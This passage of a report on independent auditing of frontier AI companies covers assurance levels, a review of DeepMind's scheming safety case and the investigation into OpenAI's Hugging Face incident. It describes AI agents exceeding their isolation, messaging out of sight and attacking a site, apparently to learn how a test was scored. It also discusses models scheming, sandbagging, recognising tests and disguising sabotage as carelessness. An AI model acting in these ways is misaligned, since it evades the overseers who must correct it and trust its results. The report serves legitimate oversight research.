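| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents, usually over some weeks | Almost everything the company says about itself | None, though she can catch glaring gaps | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
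| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews, over months | That her samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | Cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, with continuous monitoring, over years | That the monitoring works | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
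| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Suppose the maker of the pharmacy assistant ran five trials and published only the best one. An AAL-1 auditor might rerun the published scripts, get a similar error rate and find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for the test logs and probably discover the other four trials, unless the maker had deleted their logs. An AAL-3 auditor would have watched the trials as they ran. If the maker had run the other four on undisclosed computers, only an AAL-4 audit could be expected to find them.

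Most outside evaluators have less access than even AAL-1 requires. At the end of 2025, they typically used a model as any customer would and tested it once, although developers often change models after release. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw an unredacted version of a document behind the report, so it could say whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

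They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor can examine every document she receives and still not know whether the company held one back. To find out whether it had trained a secret model, for example, she would need a reliable record of how it used all its computing power, and nobody yet has a good way to produce one.

Cost is a weaker objection. California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and an audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of that amount. The same audit could be too expensive for a start-up, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small firms might not launch products if they had to pay for audits.

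The levels measure confidence that a company has told the truth, not how well anyone understands its models. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test exactly as described, but the model might still have recognised the tests. An auditor should therefore report separately on whether the company was honest and whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

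Reviewers can do useful work on the second question without seeing any secrets. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It used test results as evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

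In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that this argument did not justify using the model. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, and had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and governance. Bloomfield had helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used.

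The reviewers had very little access. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents, so the review would not count as an audit even at AAL-1.

They found that some basic information was missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident causing losses above $1 billion. DeepMind said the safety case covered "internal deployment", but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions or had written it only as research.

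The reviewers' most interesting objection was to DeepMind's claim that an AI model would need great skill to sabotage a company undetected. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing this, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers pointed to two accidents in which ordinary controls failed without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software.

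The CrowdStrike case shows that severe harm is possible without stealth. Knight Capital's loss doesn't show this, because it was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that neither company was facing an opponent, and that a model seeking to cause harm would have to get past people looking for sabotage. But if careless changes can get through, a model might only need to make a harmful change look careless.

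The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported DeepMind's claim that Gemini did not reliably match the best humans at stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. DeepMind also planned to keep improving some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, so the reviewers wanted it to state what future result would invalidate the safety case.

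The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. Their main paper describes no change that DeepMind made in response. By the time it appeared, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in use for about a year and Google had released newer models, so the review could not have affected the original release. For a review to affect a release, the developer would have to bring the reviewers in beforehand, answer their questions and give them time. The four person-months this team needed would be hard to fit into a launch schedule, although a larger team with direct access to the developer might finish sooner.

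### Investigating OpenAI's incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's brief report, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators can establish facts like these from records, and another team could check the counts using the same records.

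The agents' motive was harder to establish. METR inferred from what the agents did and wrote that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

METR had set out to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but California's lawsuit depends more on what people at OpenAI knew before the attack. A thorough report on 1,200 agents might not settle that question. An auditor investigating it would need emails, alert records and interviews with managers.

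Much of the evidence about an incident like this is on the developer's computers. Readers of a report on it need to know who selected the logs, whether investigators could speak to staff without a manager present, and whether the company could change the text. METR has proposed that investigators examine transcripts, interview employees and study whether the model's training encouraged the behaviour. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, so the two companies' terms for the investigations should be easy to compare if both publish them.

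### Who pays the auditor?

Companies have paid outside auditors to examine their accounts for more than a century. This practice shows that outsiders can review sensitive records without leaking them, but being paid by the company also gives auditors a reason to please it.

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.

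The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, when 1.9 billion euros that it claimed to hold turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. A stricter rule about fees might not have prevented this audit failure. EY needed evidence from a source independent of the company and its associates, and such evidence is also the main difference between AAL-2 and AAL-1.

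Oversight has not made financial auditors reliably thorough. In its 2023 inspections, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The accounts in those cases were not necessarily wrong, and inspectors tend to choose riskier audits. Without the inspections, nobody outside the firms would have known about the problem. It is also impossible to count the frauds that companies never tried because they expected an audit.

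AI auditors would find it harder than accountants to avoid depending on one client. Accountants' rules often treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% of its income from each. It could reduce that share by taking on other kinds of work, but consulting for the same developers would give it the same conflict of interest that Andersen had.

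Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. They don't choose between them, because there is little evidence. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

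Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as who pays her. If a developer can replace an auditor for finding too many problems, she has a reason to soften her findings even when a charity pays her salary, because she needs the developer's permission to see the next model. Assigning auditors at random would remove that pressure, but few organisations are qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier models, so developers and auditors may go on choosing each other for some years. In the meantime, requiring developers to publish their reasons for dropping an auditor would make it harder for them to switch to a more lenient one.

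### Who answers for the auditor?

A careless auditor can do more damage than no auditor, because people stop checking for themselves. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, signed off work without reading the reports. If an AI auditor did the same, the developer might sue for breach of contract, but a hospital that had relied on the audit could not, because it would have no contract with the auditor.

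American law has dealt for decades with whether accountants are liable to outsiders who rely on their audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender that had relied on a careless audit could sue the accountants for fraud but not for negligence. The judges feared that accountants would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of strangers. Securities law is stricter, because an accountant who certifies figures in a company's registration statement can be liable to investors unless she investigated reasonably.

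The fear behind *Ultramares* applies even more strongly to AI auditors, because a non-profit with 30 staff could not pay for a disaster caused by a model that millions of people use. If the law made it fully liable, it would probably refuse to examine the most dangerous models. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer is still liable for any harm. The protection should not cover an auditor who signed off without doing the work. The developer, which built the model and earns far more from it, should remain liable for the harm.

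The threat of losing the right to work may deter an auditor with few assets more than the threat of damages. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for the industry to control. The body could inspect an auditor by having another team repeat an audit with the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion.

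Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with parts of this problem. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. Senate Bill 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. An early version would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. That would have been risky, because developers would have had a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. A state should make sure it can revoke a bad auditor's licence before it rewards developers for passing audits.

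The VET AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI systems, but would not require developers to get their systems checked. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories are expected to use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

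In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works alongside staff while they develop a model, so she can see decisions that someone who tests only the finished model would miss.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it would fail that test, as Andersen would have when it was Enron's auditor. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei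 modelli Claude* describes another standard, that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive money from it. Accenture would fail that one too, because Anthropic would be paying it.

The agreement with METR is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

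These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The right to challenge redactions is a good compromise because it keeps the passage hidden but lets readers learn that an informed person thinks they should see it. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about what evaluators could not see.

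METR's access is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-3, since Anthropic still withholds some information about the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. Until it does, silence from SecureBio would not be evidence for or against the chapter's claims.

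It would be hard to give every developer a team like METR's. METR had between 21 and 50 employees at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Placing six evaluators at each of six companies would take 36 people, which might be METR's entire staff.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

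Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have to dismiss people who leak secrets, but an evaluator who can't talk freely to staff will learn mostly what managers want her to know. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't mention outside evaluators, so each contract should name the evaluators staff may speak to and promise that nobody will be punished for answering them.

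### The White House accord

The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 also includes outside auditors. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of checking. They would monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator also examine it, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

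Reporting to the board is better than reporting only to the managers who want to launch the model. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

Two months later, on 3 December, the companies agreed on the first deadlines with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim for their board committees to meet by the January date. A company could meet the December deadline by paying a consulting firm to examine one model for three weeks, or by giving independent evaluators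 desks, access to staff and the right to publish. The public will need to see the contracts to know which of these a company has done.
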